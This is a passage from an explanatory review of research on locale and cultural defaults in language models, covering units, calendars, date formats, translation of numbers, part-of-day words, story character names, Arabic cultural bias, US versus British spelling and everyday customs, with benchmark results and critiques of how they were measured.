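| First cue | The conversation up to the first cue, then the question | About 80% |
| Both cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question | Almost always |
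| Full conversation | Both cues and the rest of the conversation | Almost always |
| Stated country | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" | Always |

The choice of unit improved much more slowly. The best model in each family began with 30% to 60% of units right, and still lagged well behind its own guesses about the country after two cues. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama 3.2, a model from 2024 that seemed unable to connect a country with its units. (Other researchers measure a related difference, the explicit-implicit localization gap, by comparing a stated country with one that only the language suggests.)

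Nine of the ten countries use Celsius and only one uses US dollars, so a model that ignored every cue and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the unit conversations. The models started below this baseline, presumably because they strongly preferred metric units but did not always use them. A model can therefore score fairly high while completely failing to adapt to Americans, or to anyone who asks about a price.

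In CAPRI, the models chose the wrong unit even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". Ordinary users rarely give that instruction, which makes the results more worrying. But the prompt also required one number with one unit, which makes them less so, because a chatbot that is free to write "40 °C (104 °F)" can serve both Antoine and James without guessing where they live.

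Some of the cues also point more directly to the expected units than a name or a phone number does. In one conversation about the distance between two cats, the user remarks that it feels like 75 °F or 25 °C. A model could continue in the same system of units without inferring the country.

### Telling the model to infer the country first

Miao and colleagues found that letting models reason freely before answering helped, and that telling them to infer the user's background first helped much more. With this instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country.

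Larger models were also more likely to give the user's country as a reason for the unit. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for passages such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". Under the second prompt, they found such passages in 71% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 97% for the 32-billion-parameter version. For Google's Gemma 4, the share rose from 3% in the smallest version to 93% in the largest. The search was fairly crude and missed reasoning that made the connection without a word like "so", but the results suggest that small models often fail to take the last step, from country to unit, even when the prompt spells it out.

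The only commercial model in the test was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google built for quick everyday replies. The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Larger models and longer reasoning both narrowed the gap, so the flagship models of late 2026 probably do better, but CAPRI does not measure by how much.

People did not get every unit right either. Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country to take the chatbot's role. These participants chose the expected unit 91% of the time for users from that country, and 75% of the time for an American user included as a check. These figures overstate human accuracy because the researchers removed participants who had ignored the cues and answered in the units of the country where they now lived, which is the mistake the test was designed to detect in models.

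The conversations are in English, which might push a model towards American answers. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to the larger Qwen model. The language made the user's country easy to guess, and the model chose the right currency more often. It still answered in US dollars 29% of the time with no other cues and 5% of the time with two.

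### Metres and dollars

Without a prior conversation, the models in CAPRI most often declined to say where the user was from. When they did guess, their most common answer was the United States. They preferred metric units but mostly gave prices in dollars, which Gemini used every time.

Pairing metres with US dollars resembles the usage of international trade and science, not the everyday practice of any of the ten countries. It also fits the dollar default that Bui and colleagues found for GDP.

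How often each unit appears in text only partly explains these preferences. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" 113 million times, about twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined. That fits the models' preference for dollars. But metric and imperial units of area were about equally common, and about 70% of the mentions of speed used imperial units, yet the models still preferred metric. That preference must come partly from something else, perhaps the kind of text that surrounds a measurement or later training.

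### Time of day and amounts

Some of CAPRI's questions have no official answer. Models had to describe the time on a clock as "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" or "night", or a quantity, such as the eggs in a basket, as "few", "some", "half", "most" or "almost all". Earlier research found that people in different countries use such words differently. Miao and colleagues did not collect human answers, so they could not mark a model's answers right or wrong. Instead, they measured how often its answer changed when the user added "I am from" and a country to a neutral conversation. If the answer rarely changed for a country, they took this as a sign that the model's default might already match that country.

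| Country the user states | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.8% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| China | 1.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Israel | 1.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| India | 2.3% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Brazil | 2.3% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Average of all ten countries | 2.6% | 7.3% | 8.6% |

Compared with the neutral conversation, Qwen's and Gemma's answers changed most when the user was American, and no model's answers changed least for American users. Qwen's changed least for users from China, where its developer Alibaba is based. For one clock, Qwen answered "morning" in the neutral conversation and for a Chinese user, but "afternoon" for an American.

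The numbers are too small to conclude that Qwen answers questions about time as a Chinese speaker would. Each country's figure is based on 132 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.3 percentage points. Qwen changed two answers for China and five for the United States, but only two for Israel as well. Miao and colleagues treat the differences between countries as trends, not as a firm ranking. The order also depends on the type of cue. Gemini's answers changed least for Brazil when the user stated the country, but most for Brazil when the conversation only hinted at it through details such as the name Lucas and a mention of samba.

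A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to culture. The models' answers for different countries diverged more as cues accumulated, but many of the changes went in the same direction across countries. On the clock questions, a single cue switched one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Any extra detail might have had that effect. Testing cues unrelated to any country, such as the colour of the user's chair, would help show how much of the change is cultural.

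## Calendars, dates and number formats

Converting a date between calendars is harder than converting a temperature, because years and months differ in length and start at different times. Most countries use the Gregorian calendar for business and government. It is a solar calendar, so its year of 365 or 366 days stays aligned with the seasons. The Persian calendar is also solar, but its year begins in March. The Islamic (Hijri) calendar is lunar, and its twelve months add up to 354 or 355 days. Ramadan therefore starts about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year and passes through all the seasons in about 33 years. The Hebrew and Chinese calendars are lunisolar. Their months follow the moon, but some years have a thirteenth month to keep the calendar aligned with the seasons.

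### Ten years after Heisei 27

Japan uses Gregorian months and days but often counts years by era, for example on official documents and driving licences. Each modern era corresponds to the reign of an emperor. The Heisei era began in 1989 and ended on 30 April 2019, and the Reiwa era began the next day. To find the date ten years after September of Heisei 27, a person could go through these steps:

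1. Heisei 27 is 2015 (1989 + 27 − 1).
2. Ten years later is 2025.
3. The Heisei era ended in 2019, so 2025 belongs to Reiwa.
4. The year is Reiwa 7 (2025 − 2019 + 1).

When asked for the year ten years after Heisei 27, a model that only adds ten to the year number answers "Heisei 37", which never existed because the era ended in its 31st year. A model that starts Reiwa in 2020 instead of the middle of 2019 answers "Reiwa 6" instead of "Reiwa 7".

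In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the Japanese calendar: five open models built for Japanese, four open models trained mainly on English, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. In simple conversions from Gregorian to Japanese years, the Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were almost always right, but some of the English models often failed.

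Adding ten years was much harder. The researchers took 500 dates from the last five years of each era, so the answer always fell in the next era. One Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, was right 99% of the time across the change to Reiwa and 82% of the time across the change from Showa to Heisei in 1989. But all the Japanese and English models did badly on the changes of 1912 and 1926, and DeepSeek V3 had trouble with them too. The English models scored close to zero even on recent changes, mainly because they failed to account for Gregorian years that belong to two eras. Answers that continued the old era past its end, such as "Heisei 37", were particularly common across the change to Reiwa. The comparison between Japanese and English models is not entirely fair, because the researchers prompted each group in its own language.

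In the third task, the models had to recall the birth years of well-known Japanese people. Every model did better with Gregorian years than with Japanese ones. Even when the prompt contained three examples with Japanese years, the Japanese models sometimes defaulted to a Gregorian year, especially for people born in recent eras.

The models did not always seem to work out the Japanese year from the Gregorian one. When they gave a person's correct Japanese birth year, some Japanese models also gave the correct Gregorian year more than 80% of the time, but others did so only about half the time. If they had converted from a Gregorian year they knew, that figure should have been close to 100%.

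Sasaki and colleagues could check only llm-jp-3-13b against its training text, because no other Japanese model's developers had published theirs. The model's accuracy across each change of era correlated at 0.996 with how often years from the new era appeared in that text. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but it covers only four changes of era, which is too few to separate the effect of frequency from anything else that distinguishes recent eras from older ones.

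The evidence on birth years is weaker. The researchers suggest that models fail when Gregorian years greatly outnumber Japanese ones in the training text. But they report that accuracy rose with the ratio of Gregorian to Japanese years (a correlation of 0.94, p = 0.06), which seems to contradict their explanation.

### Converting between six calendars

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Persian, Islamic, Hebrew, Chinese and Shaka, India's national calendar. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date ten days later in another. Others ask when a festival will fall, such as the Gregorian date of Chinese New Year in three years. The researchers generated 37,380 questions, with "today" set at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2060.

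Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5%. They did considerably worse when "today" was in the future. The 34.5% overstates their ability, because half of the questions only asked whether a given date was correct, and the answer was always "yes". A model that agreed with everything would have got all of these right. On the questions that asked for a date, the models averaged only about 25% (34.5 − 18.9 ÷ 2), which was 18.9 percentage points lower than on the yes-or-no questions.

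All six models scored 4 to 17 points higher when they started from a Gregorian date than when they had to produce one. Miao, Fu and Wei suspect the training text is the reason, since most web pages carry Gregorian dates and any conversions usually start from those. The arithmetic may also contribute. Gregorian months have fixed lengths except for February, but an Islamic month can have 29 or 30 days, so it is harder to add ten days to an Islamic date.

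| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.7% |
| OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o writing and running code | 95.3% |

In the last row, GPT-4o wrote a short program that called a calendar-conversion function, ran it and read the result. The researchers had used the same function to produce the correct answers. The 95.3% score therefore shows that GPT-4o could nearly always write the right program, but not that the function's dates match the ones people actually use.

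Models have become much better at calculation since these tests, and many assistants can now run code, so 34.5% is unlikely to describe the best models of late 2026. Small models still make many mistakes, even with Gregorian dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), published in November, used 500 realistic questions on topics such as clock changes, time zones and working days. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. The test allowed only short replies and no tools, so both models might do better in ordinary use. It included 25 questions about the first date of a week, but these stated which day the week began on, so they tested arithmetic and did not test whether a model assumes that weeks start on Sunday.

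### A tool still needs to know which calendar

Every question in SPAN names both calendars, but someone in Tehran might ask for the date three weeks from now without naming either. The assistant must then choose between the Persian and Gregorian calendars before it can call a conversion function. If it chooses badly, the answer will be in the wrong calendar even if the function works correctly.

The Islamic calendar also has several versions, so naming it does not fully determine the date. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about Islam whose calendar tool uses Umm al-Qura, Saudi Arabia's official version. Some religious authorities wait until someone sees the new moon before they declare a new month, so their dates can differ by a day. The assistant adds a warning about this to its answers. A day's difference matters to someone who wants to know when to begin fasting.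 It can also affect scores on SPAN, which accepts only the date given by its own software, so an answer that is correct under another version could be marked wrong.

The same tool chooses digits by language, using Arabic-Indic digits (such as ٣ for 3) in Arabic replies and Western digits in English ones. But people in Morocco and Algeria usually write Arabic with Western digits, so this rule also ignores differences between places that share a language.

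### Is 03/04/2026 in March or April?

The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. A numeric date is ambiguous in this way when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month number. That makes 132 dates a year ambiguous (12 × 12 − 12), or about 36%. Software that tries the American order first, and switches when the result is impossible, would read nearly two-thirds of British dates correctly, so the fault is easy to miss in a quick check.

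*Locale date format in prompts misinterpreted as another region*, a support note from the business-software company SAP, describes a date error in its assistant, Joule. In the example, a user in Britain enters a date in the British order and Joule reads it as an American one. Translation software may be less predictable. *On accessibility of date formats (and superiority of YYYY-MM-DD)*, a blog post, says DeepL and Google Translate switch between the two readings for no obvious reason. Adding a leading zero, or another date elsewhere in the text, could change the result. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

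Larger tests could have measured this default but did not. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) asked models which date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. They accepted both 18 November 1997, which is correct if the starting date is 5 April, and 17 December 1997, which is correct if it is 4 May. Accepting both is fair to the models, but recording which answer each model gave would have shown whether it assumed the day or the month came first.

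A model can avoid the ambiguity in its own replies by writing the month as a word or using the international format, 2026-04-03. When a user writes an ambiguous date, a date such as 25/04/2026 elsewhere in the conversation is a strong cue, because it makes sense only with the day first. Without such a cue, the safest reply states the assumed date in words so that the user can correct it.

### How models split up dates

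*Date Fragments* is mainly about a different difficulty with written dates. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The pieces often ignore the boundaries between year, month and day. For example, a tokenizer may split 20250312, meaning 12 March 2025, into 202, 503 and 12. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao measured the damage with a score:

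F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of pieces, and N₀ is the number in an ideal split. The last term, θ, ranges from 0, when all the pieces match the ideal ones, to 1, when none do.

In American order, 10271606 is 27 October 1606. The ideal split is 10, 27 and 1606, but Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into 102, 716 and 06. This adds 0.10 to the score for breaking up the parts of the date and 0.30 × 1 because none of the pieces match the ideal ones. It adds nothing for lost separators, since the date has none, or for the number of pieces, which is ideal. The score is therefore 0.40.

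Accuracy tended to be lower where this score was higher, with a correlation of −0.61 across models and historical periods and −0.42 across models and date formats. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 71% of questions correctly when the date had slashes (as in 06/10/1990) and 61% when it had no separators. The models could usually tell whether two differently written dates were the same, with accuracies of 88% to 97%, but they had more trouble using a date in a calculation or looking up what happened on it. The score is fairly rough, and its creators acknowledge that they did not evaluate it rigorously.

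In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) extended this work to five languages and added Hijri and Chinese lunar dates. They adjusted the score to match people's judgements of how badly a date had been split. On date arithmetic, worse splitting correlated strongly with lower accuracy in Hausa, a major language of West Africa (−0.97), and in Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). They conclude that splitting is a serious obstacle in languages with less training text, and that models have learned to put the pieces back together in languages with more.

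This may explain why some models handle Hausa dates better than others, but it does not explain why models do worse in Hausa than in German. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, show the difference:

| Language | Splitting score for Gregorian dates | Accuracy on all questions about time |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.34 | 66.7% |
| Chinese | 0.16 | 65.0% |
| German | 0.12 | 64.3% |
| Arabic | 0.35 | 49.0% |
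| Hausa | 0.12 | 41.3% |

Gregorian dates have the same score in Hausa and German, but accuracy differs by 23 points between the two languages. Hijri dates, which make up a quarter of the Hausa questions, have a higher score of 0.30, but that is below the score for Gregorian dates in English. The simplest explanation for the accuracy gap is that the model is worse at Hausa generally.

In English and Chinese, accuracy had more to do with how the models represented time internally. The researchers tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the numbers in a date from a model's internal activations. The better the formula worked, the more accurate the model tended to be, with correlations of 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese. This doesn't prove that a more linear representation causes better answers, since stronger models might have both.

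Tokenization also cannot explain a preference for the American date order. A tokenizer splits 03/04/2026 in the same places whether the writer meant March 4 or April 3, so the model must get the order from the surrounding text or from its training.

The tests also contain assumptions. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao warn that their 21 formats are all Gregorian and centred on English-speaking countries, which could reinforce a Western default. The later study covers more calendars, but its plain numeric format for Chinese puts the day first, whereas people in mainland China normally put the year first.

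### Dates and decimal marks in translation

English and German use the comma and the full stop in opposite ways in numbers. In English, 123.456 is slightly more than 123, but a German reader would take it for more than 123 thousand, so a translator who leaves the number unchanged makes it a thousand times too large.

Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small models that can run on an ordinary computer. The test sentences came from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary, all with professional translations for comparison. For each number, date or time, a model could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. Kaye accepted both British and American date orders, so the test does not show whether the models prefer one.

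The best model was a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. The table shows its scores when Kaye asked only for a translation, and when the request also specified British English or the German used in Germany.

| Item | Direction | Locale not named | Locale named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | English to German | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Numbers | German to English | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Dates | English to German | 81.4% | 81.4% |
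| Dates | German to English | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| Times | English to German | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Times | German to English | 74.7% | 37.7% |

Qwen3 usually converted decimal marks correctly, but it was less reliable with dates and times. The five models' common mistakes included turning "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into "2:30 pm" and leaving the day out of a date. Some apparent failures occurred only because the scoring software could not read unusual wording, such as a date spelled out entirely in words.

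Naming the locale made little difference on average. Across all models and methods, it improved 66 of 120 results and worsened 52, for a net gain of about one point. The large drop for times translated into British English may be partly a scoring problem. Kaye checked the formats against the software locale "en", which normally means American English. If Qwen3 wrote "17:30" instead of "5:30 PM" because it was asked for British English, the software might have marked it down for adapting correctly.

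Stating the rules in the prompt, for example that German uses a decimal comma and the 24-hour clock, worked better. It raised the average for the five models from 50.3% to 53.3%, and some gains were much larger. TowerInstruct, a translation model, scored 20.5% on times translated into German with a plain request, 23.7% when the request named the locale and 51.3% when the prompt gave the rules. It could evidently apply the 24-hour clock more often than it did when told only "German (de_DE)". Kaye did not test larger models, which may not need this help.

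### When night begins

Words for times of day can be ambiguous even when everyone uses the same clock. CAPRI asked models to choose between words such as "afternoon" and "evening" but had no human answers for comparison. *Good Night at 4 pm?!* (Shwartz, 2022) asked online workers in four countries when each part of the day starts and ends. They largely agreed about the morning and placed noon in a short period around 12 pm. They differed more about the afternoon and evening, and the countries' average times for the start of night were hours apart.

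| Country | People asked | Average start of night | Average October sunset in the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 6:59 pm | 6:30 pm |
| Italy | 58 | 6:22 pm | 6:30 pm |
| India | 100 | 4:49 pm | 5:52 pm |
| Brazil | 91 | 3:16 pm | Not compared |

Many of the Brazilian workers pointed out that Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night. That explains why night would start earlier in Brazil, but 3:16 pm is still hard to believe. Averages of clock times can be misleading. If four people say that night begins at 7 pm and a fifth says midnight, which a computer may store as 0:00, the simple average is 3:12 pm. A few midnight answers could account for much of the difference between countries. The Indian figure also combines several languages, since only 16% of the workers there gave Hindi as their native language and 35% gave Tamil.

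Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, compared when people tweeted greetings such as "good morning". The average time for "good night" was 7:49 pm in Britain and 9:10 pm in Canada, and it was later in southern Europe. Times also differed by language within the United States, where people tweeted "buenos días" at 8:09 am on average and "good morning" at 8:33 am. These times show when people greet each other, not necessarily when they think the morning starts.

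Shwartz also tried to learn the hours from Wikipedia, by collecting clock times that appeared in the same paragraph as words like "morning". The resulting schedule matched the workers' answers for 90% of the minutes in the day in Italian and 84% in English, but only 65% in Portuguese. The schedules were least plausible where one word dominated the examples. In Finnish, 82% of the examples contained the word for "night", and the resulting schedule had night lasting from 4 pm until noon.

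## Names, spelling and everyday customs

Testers can usually mark a reply about units or calendars right or wrong because these have official standards, but no standard covers the name of a story's hero or what to eat for breakfast. Researchers therefore look for defaults in names and customs by counting how often a model picks each option and comparing the counts with an expected distribution. As with LocQA, how strong a default looks depends heavily on which distribution they expect.

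### Names in stories

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) draws on 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German between May and July 2026. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each story had to include five things, shown to the model as pictures or listed as words. Most of the stories came from trials of ways to make names more varied. The evidence on default names comes from the roughly 200 stories that each model wrote without instructions about names.

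The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

Chance of a shared name = Σ c(c − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is the sum of c(c − 1) over all names, divided by N(N − 1), where N is the number of named characters and c is the number with a particular name. If ten characters include four Elaras, two Leos and four characters with unique names, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 16%. The average across 19 models was 7.3%, excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named anyone. In the American birth records used for comparison, the most common name belongs to 0.7% of babies, so the chance that two babies share a name must be below 0.7%.

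| Language | Commonest names in the stories | Commonest names in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara 18.0%, Tiber 12.3%, Leo 7.5% | Jacob 0.7%, Michael 0.6%, Ethan 0.6% |
| Spanish | Leo 9.2%, Elara 5.3%, Elias 5.0% | María 12.3%, José 5.5%, Juan 3.1% |
| French | Leo 16.6%, Elara 7.1%, Lea 6.6% | Leo 0.7%, Gabriel 0.7%, Raphaël 0.6% |
| German | Elias 10.0%, Elara 8.4%, Lina 5.7% | Sophie 1.0%, Marie 1.0%, Charlotte 0.9% |

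Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in the stories in all four languages. Leo in French was the only top-five name that was also in the top five of the matching registry, so the default is not simply the most popular Western names. A model that copied the registries would name about one in eight Spanish characters María, and would have no American name anywhere near as common as Elara. The comparison is rough because the registries cover different periods. The American figures are from 2008 and miss later fashions, while the Spanish figures are cumulative and include older generations.

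The language of the story still made a large difference. On average, any two languages shared only about nine of their 50 most common names. Names also varied by model. Tiber came almost entirely from Google's Gemma 3, while Elias was the most common name from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in every language. The developer's country mattered less. Of two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 used Elara most often and DeepSeek V4 Flash used Leo.

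Models chose fewer ordinary local names when they were told to avoid their favourites. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid, the share of English characters whose names appeared in the American registry fell from 52% to 20%. In German, the share fell from 43% to 9%. Gemma 3 switched to names such as Hemlock and Fitzwilliam.

The prompts may have encouraged some of this. The required story elements included a phoenix, which suits fantasy better than a story about office workers. All four languages are European, so the results do not show what names the models would give characters in Hindi or Swahili.

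### Western names and drinks in Arabic

An older test covers Arabic. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) took 628 sentences from Twitter and removed a name, food, drink or other cultural item from each. Of these sentences, 250 clearly referred to Arab culture and 378 were neutral. The paper then compared the probabilities a model assigned to Arab and Western items for each gap. In the example behind the title, a sentence mentions going for a drink after Islamic prayer, and the model suggests alcohol.

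The score is the percentage of Arab-Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability. Suppose a model ranks four names, from most to least probable, as John, Ahmed, David, Khalid. John ranks above both Arab names and David ranks above Khalid, so the Western name ranks higher in three of the four pairs, for a score of 75%. A score of 50% means the model favors neither side. For a sentence about Arab culture, the ideal is close to 0%.

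| Model | Neutral sentences | Sentences about Arab culture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 61% | 62% |
| BLOOM, a multilingual open model | 62% | 63% |
| JAIS, trained on Arabic and English | 52% | 51% |
| AraBERT (large version), trained only on Arabic | 49% | 48% |

Naous and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western items even in Arabic. Scores on culturally neutral sentences support this for GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, but JAIS and AraBERT were close to even. More strikingly, the scores barely changed when the sentence was about Arab culture, so even the models with no Western default failed to adapt. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence made most models favor Western items less often, while adding the label "Arab" had little effect.

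It is hard to tell from the scores what a user would have seen, because the method compares random items from long lists. A model could always suggest a common Arab dish first and still rank pizza above obscure Arab dishes in many of these comparisons. The models are also several years old, and the researchers could not score GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

A name can also affect the rest of a story. When the researchers asked models for Arabic stories about characters with given names, those about Arab characters used the word "poor" more often, and many opened with a birth into "a poor and modest family". (Models can also treat a user's own name as a cue to their culture.)

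### American and British English

Spelling has recognised standards, but English has several of them. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British English using 1,813 pairs such as "color" and "colour". Short answers often contain none of these words, so they also built a tool that looks at phrases of two to five words. The tool looks up how often each phrase occurs in American and in British books, and works out a weighted score:

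Score for a phrase = log₂(American frequency ÷ British frequency) × (difference between the frequencies ÷ their sum)

For example, a phrase that is four times as common in American books scores 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 for American English. A phrase that is twice as common in British books scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 for British English. An answer with only these two phrases is 78% American (1.2 ÷ 1.53), so the tool classifies it as American. The tool gives more weight to phrases that contain one of the 1,813 pairs. On 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, it identified the right variety 93% of the time.

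The researchers asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English (en-GB)". The questions were either factual searches or informal requests for an explanation. The table shows the percentage of answers that the tool classed as American.

| Model | Developer's country | Factual, English | Factual, British English | Informal, English | Informal, British English |
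|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | Britain | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

All ten models leaned American by default, wherever their developers were based. Asking for British English had a large effect on the seven bigger models but very little on the three smallest. StableLM 2, a British model, had one of the weakest responses, probably because it is very small.

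The tool classed 45% of GPT-4o's factual answers as American, but that isn't the share that used American spellings such as "color". The tool has to class every answer as British or American, even when nothing in it would strike a British reader as American. It wrongly classed no more than about a tenth of the BBC passages as American, but those passages were about England. An answer about baseball might contain phrases that are common in American books, however it is spelled. The researchers could have found out how much of the 45% is a real failure by running the tool on answers that British people wrote to the same questions.

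By default, the models seem to reproduce the mix of English in their training text. The same tool classed 72% to 80% of the text in six pretraining collections and 66% to 79% of the models' answers as American. In 21 public datasets for later training, American forms made up 76% of the words that matched one of the pairs. This seems to differ from the earlier example of the emergency number, where a moderate lean in the training text can become a total default in the answers.

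Users may also want a model to keep to one variety of English. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (Nielsen, Kirov and Roark, 2023) tested whether a British spelling early in a text made models favour British spellings later. A large version of T5, an early Google model, had partly learned to do this with real words, but not with invented words spelled in a British or American way. It was still only somewhat consistent after further training on balanced text, and GPT-2 had similar limits. Both models are much older and weaker than current assistants.

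### Twelve cultures and 304 everyday questions

DiSCo, the multiple-choice test by Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, covers customs to do with food, family and leisure. Each of its 304 questions has four answers, each from a different culture and all meant to be equally valid. For the question "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (Britain). The models aren't told which culture each option comes from.

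The researchers tested six models in English: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3n E4B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. They put the options in four different orders, because models sometimes favour a particular letter. Each question came with four levels of context:

1. No information about the user.
2. The user's location.
3. The location, plus a statement that the user wants a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice".
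4. A fact about each option, such as "Porridge is a common breakfast in West Java", but no location.

Some cultures appear in more questions than others, so the researchers adjusted for this with a selection share:

Selection share = (times picked ÷ times offered) ÷ the sum of this ratio for all 12 cultures

If models treated all 12 cultures alike, each would have a share of 1/12, or 0.083. With no context, the average shares were 0.182 for Britain, 0.170 for the United States, 0.098 for China and 0.097 for South Korea. At the low end, the shares were 0.047 for Assam in India and 0.030 each for Ethiopia and northern Nigeria.

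Each question has four options, so an even share of 0.083 corresponds to picking an option 25% of the time it is offered. Multiplying the other shares by the same factor of about three, we find that the models picked the British option about 55% of the time it was offered, the American one 51%, and the Ethiopian one 9%.

### Is an even split the right comparison?

An even split gives Assam the same weight as the United States and counts West Java separately from the rest of Indonesia. It has the same weakness as LocQA's regional baseline, because people who ask about breakfast in English are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A lean towards British and American answers could therefore be a reasonable guess, but that would not fully explain the results, since the British option did slightly better than the American one even though the United States has about five times as many people as Britain.

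Some of the options are also common to more than one culture. People eat eggs in most of the world, and porridge is a traditional breakfast in both Britain and West Java. A model that picks "toast" may be choosing the food recognised in the most countries, which is a sensible answer to a question about what "people usually" eat, rather than assuming a British user. If British and American options tend to be more widespread, DiSCo would overstate the preference for those countries. The forced choice probably exaggerates that preference further, as it did in Wang and Suresh's study.

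### What happens when the user gives a location

When the prompt gave the user's location, the models picked the matching option 43% (GPT-5.4 Nano) to 57% (Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2) of the time. When the prompt also asked for a locally appropriate choice, the range rose to 50% to 66%. Picking at random would match 25% of the time. The table compares the three least-picked cultures with the average.

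| User's culture | Matching option picked with no context | Picked with location and request |
|---|---|---|
| Assam | About 14% | 55% |
| Ethiopia | About 9% | 49% |
| Northern Nigeria | About 9% | 41% |
| Average of all 12 | About 25% | 60% |

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues compared the four cultures that the models picked most (Britain, the United States, South Korea and China) with the three in the table. They report that the gap between the two groups grew in all six models, from 0.10–0.12 with no context to 0.15–0.19 with the location and request. They conclude that a chatbot that personalises its answers through prompts could become more unequal.

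That conclusion appears to compare gaps on two different scales. The first gap is between selection shares, which add up to 1 across all 12 cultures. The second is too large to be a gap of that kind, because it would leave almost nothing for the other five cultures. It fits a gap in how often the models picked the matching option, a rate that can reach 100% for every culture at once. On that scale, the gap with no context is about 0.3, so the added context seems to have cut the gap by nearly half, although Ethiopian and northern Nigerian users still got a matching answer less often than most.

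A model that picks the wrong option for an Ethiopian user may simply not know which option is Ethiopian. The researchers describe these failures as the "stickiness" of a preference, but their test, DiSCo, can't separate preference from ignorance because it gives the model either the location or the four facts, never both. If a model given both picked the right option nearly every time, that would show its earlier mistakes came from missing knowledge.

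Providing the facts alone changed the answers little. Ethiopia's share rose from 3.0% to 4.5%, while Britain and the United States together stayed at about 35%. The researchers take this as evidence that the preference is deeply rooted. But learning that porridge is common in West Java gives a model no reason to choose porridge when it doesn't know where the user lives. The order of the facts also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

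### When the default is Japan

Models favor a different country when they have to choose the place themselves. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, 2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and translated them into 24 languages. They left the place blank and told the model, "Choose yourself the place." Another model identified the countries in each reply and was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked.

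The eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among the remaining answers, Japan came first in five models and tied with the United States in Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o mini and Command R chose the United States more often than Japan.

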